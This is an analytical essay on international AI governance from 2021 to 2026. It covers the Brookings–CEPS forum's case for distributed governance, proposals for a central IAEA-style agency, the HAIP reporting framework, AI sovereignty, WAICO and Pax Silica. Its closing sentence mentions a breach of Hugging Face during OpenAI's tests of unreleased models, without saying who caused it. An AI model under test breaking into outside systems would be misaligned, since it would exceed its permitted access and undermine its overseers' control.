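In 2021 Kerry and colleagues argued that AI policies would be easiest to align while they were new. They may be right, though policies are also easiest to reverse at that stage.

### A network of networks

Three of the 2021 authors revisited their recommendations in February 2025. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) listed the areas they had picked out and described what governments had since done about definitions, risk and standards, without claiming credit for it. They mainly argued for distributed governance, in which many linked bodies make international AI policy without a central authority directing them.

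The forum's three founders wrote the paper with Andrew Wyckoff, who had directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation. The forum's leaders had presented an outline, titled "recipe for global governance", at Dialogue 22 in May 2024, where they compared a network built on existing organisations with a new international body that would coordinate the work.

Kerry and colleagues argue that developers do not fully understand what their most advanced models can do, and that a model can gain abilities after release when others train it further. The same methods that help to discover drugs could also help to design biological weapons. Few companies and countries can build the most advanced models, but almost every country will feel their effects. Kerry and colleagues conclude that no single government or body could keep up with the technology and its effects.

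Kerry and colleagues offer the internet as a model for AI governance. It has no central governing body, and data can travel between two points by many routes, so when one fails, traffic takes another. Similarly, if talks in one AI forum stall, those in another can continue. Some efforts will duplicate others, which Kerry and colleagues consider an advantage because governments can see which ones work.

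They also appeal to Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its members. The reasoning is that *n* members can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten organisations can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190. This is the weakest part of the comparison, because the formula counts possible connections, and a ministry needs staff for every connection it uses. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a policy brief from New York University, cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide. Those could form almost 2.5 million pairs, but that number doesn't help a small country with one AI official decide which initiatives the official should attend.

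ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet names and addresses, is better evidence. A US agency originally appointed its board. When the US government gave up that role, a new scheme, which has lasted, made the board accountable to the internet's "stakeholders". Kerry worked on the change, first as an official and later as a lawyer at a firm that advised on it. He and his co-authors admit that AI raises far broader questions than internet addresses do, and that the internet's open design also spread harmful material and left security to be added later.

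The example has two further problems. ICANN is itself a central body, needed for one narrow job because two websites cannot share an address. Internet standards are also largely self-enforcing, since a network that ignores them loses its connection to everyone else, whereas a company that ignores a voluntary AI safety code can go on selling its model.

The argument is more convincing when Kerry and colleagues turn to who should do what. They want different coalitions for different functions, each as large as its job requires:

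- **Early rules for advanced models** can start in the G7, whose members host many of the developers. In 2023 it agreed on a code of conduct through its Hiroshima AI Process. Another 49 governments then joined a group supporting the process, and the OECD developed a way for companies to report on what they do.
- **Technical standards** need a broader group. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC has members from 59 countries.
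- For access to AI in poorer countries, they see the UN as an organiser and catalyst. Development banks, companies and national governments would supply most of the money and expertise.
- Limits on military AI depend on the US and China, because no wider agreement can work without those two.

The list also explains why they call efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited". A body that included everyone could agree on little while the US and China compete, and would be slow to do even that. For example, China signed the declaration at the 2023 Bletchley summit but not the one at the next summit, in Seoul.

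Calling a central body "premature" implies that it might be right later, while calling it "ill-suited" implies that it would be the wrong design at any time. Kerry and colleagues do not say what would have to change before they would support one.

The paper appeared on 10 February 2025, as governments met in Paris for the next AI summit. China signed the summit's declaration, but the US and the UK declined to. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that like-minded allies can cooperate most deeply, but it also suggests that a universal body could have agreed on little that week.

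### The case for a central body

In May 2023 OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international agency to oversee efforts to build superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them, for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea.

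The proposed central body for AI would cover only the handful of developers at the frontier and leave hospital software and hiring tools to national regulators. This narrow scope makes the proposal stronger. Kerry and colleagues themselves write that very few companies can build frontier models, which makes inspection more practical. A voluntary code that most developers follow would offer little protection if one reckless developer could harm everyone.

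Kerry and colleagues answer that AI, unlike nuclear energy, is a general-purpose technology. That is a good reason not to make one agency responsible for all of AI, but it is a weaker objection to a proposal that covers only the most capable systems.

Camelli and de Mooij make a different case, based on legitimacy. They cite figures that 118 countries take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance and that more than 150 have no computing hubs for AI. They argue that rules written by the G7 and similar clubs will reflect the interests of those who already have the technology. Only the UN includes every state, and it can also bring in companies and civil society. They add that work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only when governments brought scattered efforts into a single framework.

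They propose a UN roadmap with six annexes. One would set out a common way to test frontier models, and another a mechanism to make national rules compatible. Governments would work on the roadmap through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual two-day UN meeting created in 2025. But the General Assembly designed the Dialogue to exclude negotiations and gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it seems unlikely to produce six negotiated annexes. The proposal refers to UN leadership, but it would leave existing bodies in place and offer several ways to coordinate them, so it is closer to the forum's position than it first appears.

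### Speed, legitimacy, gaps and enforcement

So far, the network has moved faster than the UN. The G7 started the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and had a code of conduct before the end of the year. The UN convened its advisory body on AI in 2023, received the final report in 2024, created the Global Dialogue in August 2025 and scheduled its first meeting for July 2026. Camelli and de Mooij concede that the G7 and the OECD can move faster on technical standards. However, the G7 was quick partly because its code is voluntary, and governments agree more readily to commitments they don't have to enforce.

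The UN's supporters have the better argument on legitimacy. Kerry and colleagues accept that G7 initiatives need wider participation, but the 49 governments that later joined the Hiroshima group were supporting a text that seven countries and the EU had written. Universal membership has limits too. The UN's advisory body proposed a fund, managed by the UN Secretariat, to help countries build AI capacity, but the General Assembly did not support it.

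The two sides also disagree about the effects of overlap between institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts, like the forum's leaders, that many institutions will govern AI. But it lists redundancy among the drawbacks, along with gaps, incoherence and weak accountability, and warns that governments may choose whichever forum suits them. It also treats cyberspace as a warning about great-power rivalry, whereas Kerry and colleagues see the internet as an example to follow. Overlap provides a backup if one of several bodies doing the same job fails, but it does not fill gaps that no body covers.

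The Hiroshima code, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act do not subject all frontier developers to compulsory inspection across borders. The first two are voluntary. The AI Act is binding and carries large fines, but it applies only to companies that do business in the EU or whose systems are used there. The best objection to an IAEA-style inspectorate is that it would have no power over the leading developers unless the US and China agreed to admit it. Kerry and colleagues make this point about military AI, but it applies equally to their own network, because adding more forums does not produce that agreement either.

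## New leadership and published dialogues, 2025 to 2026

One of the forum's three leaders changed between early 2025 and early 2026. On 30 January 2025 Brookings (2025) announced that Elham Tabassi would direct its institution-wide Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. Tabassi started on 10 March, after more than 25 years in the civil service. Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at NIST, lead author of its voluntary 2023 risk framework, and vice-chair of the OECD's working party on AI governance. The announcement did not mention the forum, but by June 2026 Brookings listed Kerry, Tabassi and Renda as the forum's co-leaders.

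Meltzer, one of the forum's founders, left Brookings during the same period. Broadband Breakfast's *American AI in a Changing World* (2025) still called him a Brookings senior fellow when he moderated a panel at a forum conference on 21 October 2025. By 21 January 2026 he had joined Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, as Principal, Global AI Policy, according to a note in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The date of his departure does not seem to be public. His new employer is a donor to both institutes.

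The forum lost its trade specialist and gained Tabassi, an engineer who had written the kind of voluntary framework it often recommends. Much of its later work, on company reporting and on how AI rules fit together, suits that background. But the forum had taken up these subjects before Tabassi arrived. Its participants heard a presentation on the Hiroshima AI Process in October 2023.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima process

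Dialogue 26, on 27 May 2025, covered the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The framework is a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its 39 questions, in seven sections, cover topics such as how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems and labels AI-generated content.

Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, published their study of the first round in January 2026. Its ten authors included Kerry, Meltzer and Tabassi, but no one from CEPS. They read the 24 submissions that the OECD had received by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for AI companies and civil society groups.

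Nine submissions came from Japan and seven from the United States. The list that Bogen and colleagues attached to the study includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a South Korean preparatory school. It does not include Meta or any organisation from Australia, Singapore or the UK, three of the seven FCAI governments.

The framework sets no page limit or fixed format, which made it easy for very different organisations to take part but made their answers hard to compare. Submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Many questions asked only whether an organisation did something, so companies could reply that they had a privacy policy without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data.

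Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The organisations described safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. Some leading model developers relied heavily on links to their own policy documents. The researchers suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could.

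About half of the survey's respondents knew of the framework but not its details. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, where people interested in AI policy are easy to find, so awareness among companies in general is probably lower.

The main recommendations were:

- **Clearer questions.** The OECD should say which questions apply to developers, to businesses that use AI and to small firms, and give examples of good answers.
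- **Easier comparison.** It should add some structured questions and quantitative measures, and let readers filter reports by size or type of organisation.
- **Audit information.** Companies should disclose whether anyone independent has checked parts of their report, who did so and what they found.
- **More participants.** Governments could count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI. The OECD could offer a shorter version of the questionnaire and open it to organisations from 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process but do not qualify to report.

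These changes would make the reports more useful, but a company could follow all the advice and still publish claims that no outsider had checked, because the study asks companies only to disclose audits, not to commission them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all donors to Brookings, had submitted reports, and Meltzer was working for Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. Bogen and colleagues disclosed both the donations and his new job. They criticize large developers and don't appear to be protecting them.

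Two months later, a notice on the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page said that a streamlined second version was being piloted. The study had also recommended more streamlined questions, but the notice does not list the changes. The OECD had its own reasons to revise the form, since companies had already told it that they were unsure how to answer. At the forum's July 2026 dialogue, speakers described an updated framework with additional data sources. They also described efforts to spread an existing OECD scheme for classifying AI incidents. Neither closely matches a recommendation in the study.

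The update came out in May 2026, around a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. According to Tanner and colleagues, the texts from the G7 leaders' meeting at Évian in June did not mention the Hiroshima process. The framework can continue without such a mention, but companies join it voluntarily and partly for its prestige, so the omission doesn't help attract them.

### AI sovereignty and the American stack

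Dialogue 27, held on 23 July 2025, was about AI sovereignty, a government's effort to control the AI systems, data, computing power and skills its country depends on. The same day, the White House released its AI Action Plan, which aimed for American "dominance" in AI and promoted exports of "full-stack" American technology, from chips to applications.

The forum held a public conference on the plan in Washington on 21 October. Brookings' *The American AI Stack and the World* reports that Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counted more than 100 sovereign AI projects since the launch of ChatGPT. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven, warned that American talk of values and dominance could strain relations with Europe unless it came with real partnerships. Marc-Étienne Ouimette, a Canadian policy consultant, wanted Canada to look for leverage in energy, minerals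 and access to computing power. Speakers from Asia, Latin America and Africa wanted local ownership of AI but said their regions would need partners to achieve it.

Sovereignty is also a theme of the International AI Summit in Brussels. The forum or its founders helped to curate the summit's 2023 and 2025 editions. Forum Global's event page, *The International AI Summit 26*, includes sovereignty in the title of the 2 December 2026 edition.

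In the forum's report on the subject, published on 17 February 2026, Tanner and colleagues argue that almost no country can control all of its AI supply, because each layer depends on others and companies in a few countries dominate many of them. China, for example, processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. After the US tightened its controls on chip exports in 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two elements used in making chips.

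As an alternative they propose "managed interdependence", a phrase that the China scholar Samm Sacks had used at the October conference. A government that follows this approach accepts that it will depend on others and tries to set the terms. The report goes through the layers one by one:

| Layer | Main dependence | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China refines most of several critical minerals | Buy from allies, stockpile, recycle |
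| Energy and water | Data centres need cheap, reliable power and often scarce water | Expand grids, vary energy sources, cool more efficiently |
| Chips | American designs, Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory, Dutch and Japanese machinery | Spread production among allies, keep reserves |
| Networks | Fragile undersea cables and few equipment makers | Add routes and suppliers |
| Cloud computing | A few American companies, or Chinese ones in China | Use several providers, require compatible systems |
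| Software tools | Mostly American | Support open standards |
| Data | Large platforms hold much of it | Release public data, build national data sets |
| Models | American and Chinese developers lead | Adapt downloadable models, build capacity to test them |
| Applications | Many countries, but they inherit the dependences above | Adapt to local needs, keep suppliers replaceable |
| Talent | The US attracts many of the best researchers | Fund research, ease immigration |
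| Regulation | EU, American and Chinese rules differ | Join standards work, coordinate where possible |

Tanner and colleagues want governments to ask four questions about each layer. Would a disruption there delay everything else? Could the government improve its position within about three to five years? Are there real alternatives to the current suppliers? Can rules, extra suppliers or technical design reduce the risk where dependence is unavoidable?

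A mid-sized country with no chip industry might ask these questions about chips. It would find that a shortage would stop most of its AI plans, that it could not build an advanced factory in five years, and that there are few other suppliers. It would do better to hold reserves and write software that runs on several kinds of chip. The answers would be more encouraging for a medical application in its own language, and public money might achieve more there.

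None of the four questions covers how much the extra security is worth. A second cloud provider or a reserve of chips costs money every year, so a government needs some way to decide when to stop paying. The report's ranking of countries is also rough, because countries get points for top-five places in various data sets, including a 2021 count of data centres. This method puts EU members in the lead in every layer except computing hardware, although the report lists the Netherlands as a key source of the machines that make advanced chips.

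Tanner and colleagues want the US to sell separate parts of its technology, adapted to local needs, because most countries can't absorb a complete American system and talk of dominance won't reassure them. They also cite competition from China. Users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had downloaded Chinese models 818 million times and American ones 601 million times. Tanner and colleagues advise the EU to build its public computing centres where energy is cheap and AI expertise is strong, instead of giving every member state a share. They also wanted any delay to the AI Act to have a fixed end date, which the EU set in June 2026.

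Tanner and colleagues recommend that smaller AI powers combine two strategies. The first is to follow India, which builds public digital services on largely foreign cloud computing and gradually brings in domestic suppliers. The second is to pool their strengths in a "third AI stack", separate from the American and Chinese ones, with Airbus and CERN cited as precedents. Australia and Canada might supply minerals, the Netherlands chip-making machines, and Japan and South Korea memory chips.

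In 2020 the forum's founders used CERN as their model for joint American and European research. In 2026 the forum's leaders used the same example for a project that would make other countries less dependent on the US. The likely partners include Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, the UK and several EU members, almost all of the forum's participants other than the US. The report still allows a large role for American cloud companies, but a successful third stack would compete with them.

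### Tools for mapping AI governance

Participants in Dialogue 28, on 18 November 2025, discussed the electricity and water that data centres use. Participants in Dialogue 29, on 31 March 2026, discussed why better AI was not automatically producing broad economic gains and asked for measures of adoption that work across countries, according to Brookings.

For most of its history, the forum had published only a few sentences on each dialogue. In July and August 2026, it published full briefing guides and summaries for two dialogues. The first summary, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), dates the meeting to 26 April 2026. That date is probably wrong, because it was a Sunday and less than four weeks after Dialogue 29. The July briefing guide refers to this meeting as the previous dialogue, which places it between 31 March and the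 summary's publication on 17 July.

Participants discussed *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft report that offers three tools for making sense of the many laws, standards and codes on AI:

- **The stack** sorts these instruments by how abstract they are, from broad principles down to practical controls. It grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025.
- **The map** shows which subjects each instrument covers, such as safety or transparency. The subjects come from the OECD principles and the NIST framework that Tabassi led.
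- **Anchors and hooks** describe how instruments connect. An anchor is one that others build on, and a hook is the link from a later instrument back to it.

The same instrument can be both an anchor and a hook. For example, the HAIP reporting framework is an anchor for other tools for identifying and managing risk, and a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act.

With such links, a firm could learn that following one standard already meets most of another's requirements, and a small country could get help if its only AI official cannot follow every initiative. The draft's central claim is that AI governance can be coherent without all governments adopting the same rules. That goal is more modest than the common definition, shared approach to risk and agreed redlines of 2021, and it requires less agreement among governments that no longer agree on much. A map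 can show the official where two rules conflict, but someone still has to persuade a government to change one of them.

Tanner and colleagues report that participants saw other limits. The map would need constant updating, and the term "anchor" would stop being useful if it covered too many instruments. The OECD's principles and definition of AI came closest to a universal anchor. The HAIP framework was another popular example, although the G7 leaders' silence in June suggests that an anchor can lose political support fairly quickly.

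Participants disagreed most sharply over human rights in technical standards. One argued that standards work across borders because they are not political, and that writing human rights requirements into them would destroy the consensus behind them. Others replied that standards must take account of human rights, constitutional commitments and international law. As a compromise, a standard for hiring software could require testers to measure errors separately for men and women, and let legislators decide how large a gap is acceptable. But choosing what to measure also reflects a view about which harms matter, so standards can't be as neutral as the first participant wanted.

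Participants also complained that small organisations and civil society groups struggle to take part in ISO's work, a problem that the public funding proposed in the 2021 report was meant to reduce. A more encouraging example came from Singapore, whose government matches companies with outside testers who examine their AI products for problems such as discrimination in hiring. Demand was strong enough that the government added an accreditation scheme for the testers. The programme resembles the sandboxes in the 2021 report, but it belongs to one government, whereas the forum had proposed a shared platform.

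### China's new organisation and Pax Silica

The dialogue of 23 July 2026 reviewed that summer's international AI meetings. Tanner and colleagues report mixed but fairly positive views of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that month. Several participants saw it as a real chance for poorer countries to influence AI policy, while others found the discussion abstract. The UN had authorised only one more session. One speaker thought the UN could coordinate existing bodies as a conductor does an orchestra, an idea close to the forum's own concept of distributed governance.

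Speakers at the dialogue were more sceptical of two projects led by the great powers. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Chinese officials presented it as open to all and as a way to help countries build their own AI. Speakers pointed out that it had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as mostly a matter of appearances. Some thought China had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download. Speakers disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers already took catastrophic risks from AI seriously or would do so only after seeing evidence of human-level AI.

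Pax Silica, launched by the US State Department in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten new partners, including the EU, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Several participants asked what it offered them, since it had no public plan and little money for its ambitions. Its first funding call was for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports.

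Several participants also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica together would push countries to choose between two camps. In principle a country could join both, since WAICO promises development help and Pax Silica promises secure supply chains. The pressure to choose would come more from Washington and Beijing than from the agreements themselves.

### American policy and a forum of allies

The forum's founders had counted on shared values and interests, but by mid-2026 many of America's partners worried about whether they could keep using American AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to the most advanced American models after the US government held up the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

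The reading list for the July dialogue includes Kerry's 1 July article, whose title says that the embargo on Anthropic's models "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting AI. The embargo also exposes a weakness in managed interdependence. Much of the February report's advice relies on allied suppliers, but spreading orders among American companies offers no protection when the American government cuts off supply.

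Washington also changed how it handled advanced models at home. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and ruled out compulsory licences. It put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and left NIST with a consultative role. This is awkward for the forum because NIST's standards and risk framework were among the easiest American work for other governments to build on. NIST's AI centre has testing agreements with several leading developers, but Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether its tests would connect to the new system.

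The EU had meanwhile delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, so it and the United States were in one respect closer than in 2021, since neither was in a hurry to impose new duties on companies. That leaves a forum on regulatory cooperation with less to work on. The United States still works with allies, and at the June summit it issued a joint statement on AI and growth with 34 other countries. But it cooperates mainly on supply chains and exports, while the forum's founders had hoped for common rules.

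Brookings still lists the US among the participating governments, but outsiders cannot tell whether senior American officials still attend. In July, participants agreed that any international forum would make more progress with the US involved.

No summary of a later dialogue seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and there is no sign of another change in leadership. Tabassi was still at Brookings in September and took part in a discussion of runaway AI and the race with China in its *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). The forum had taken up related concerns in July, when participants discussed how little outsiders know about safety practices inside AI companies. One participant cited a recent breach of Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models.
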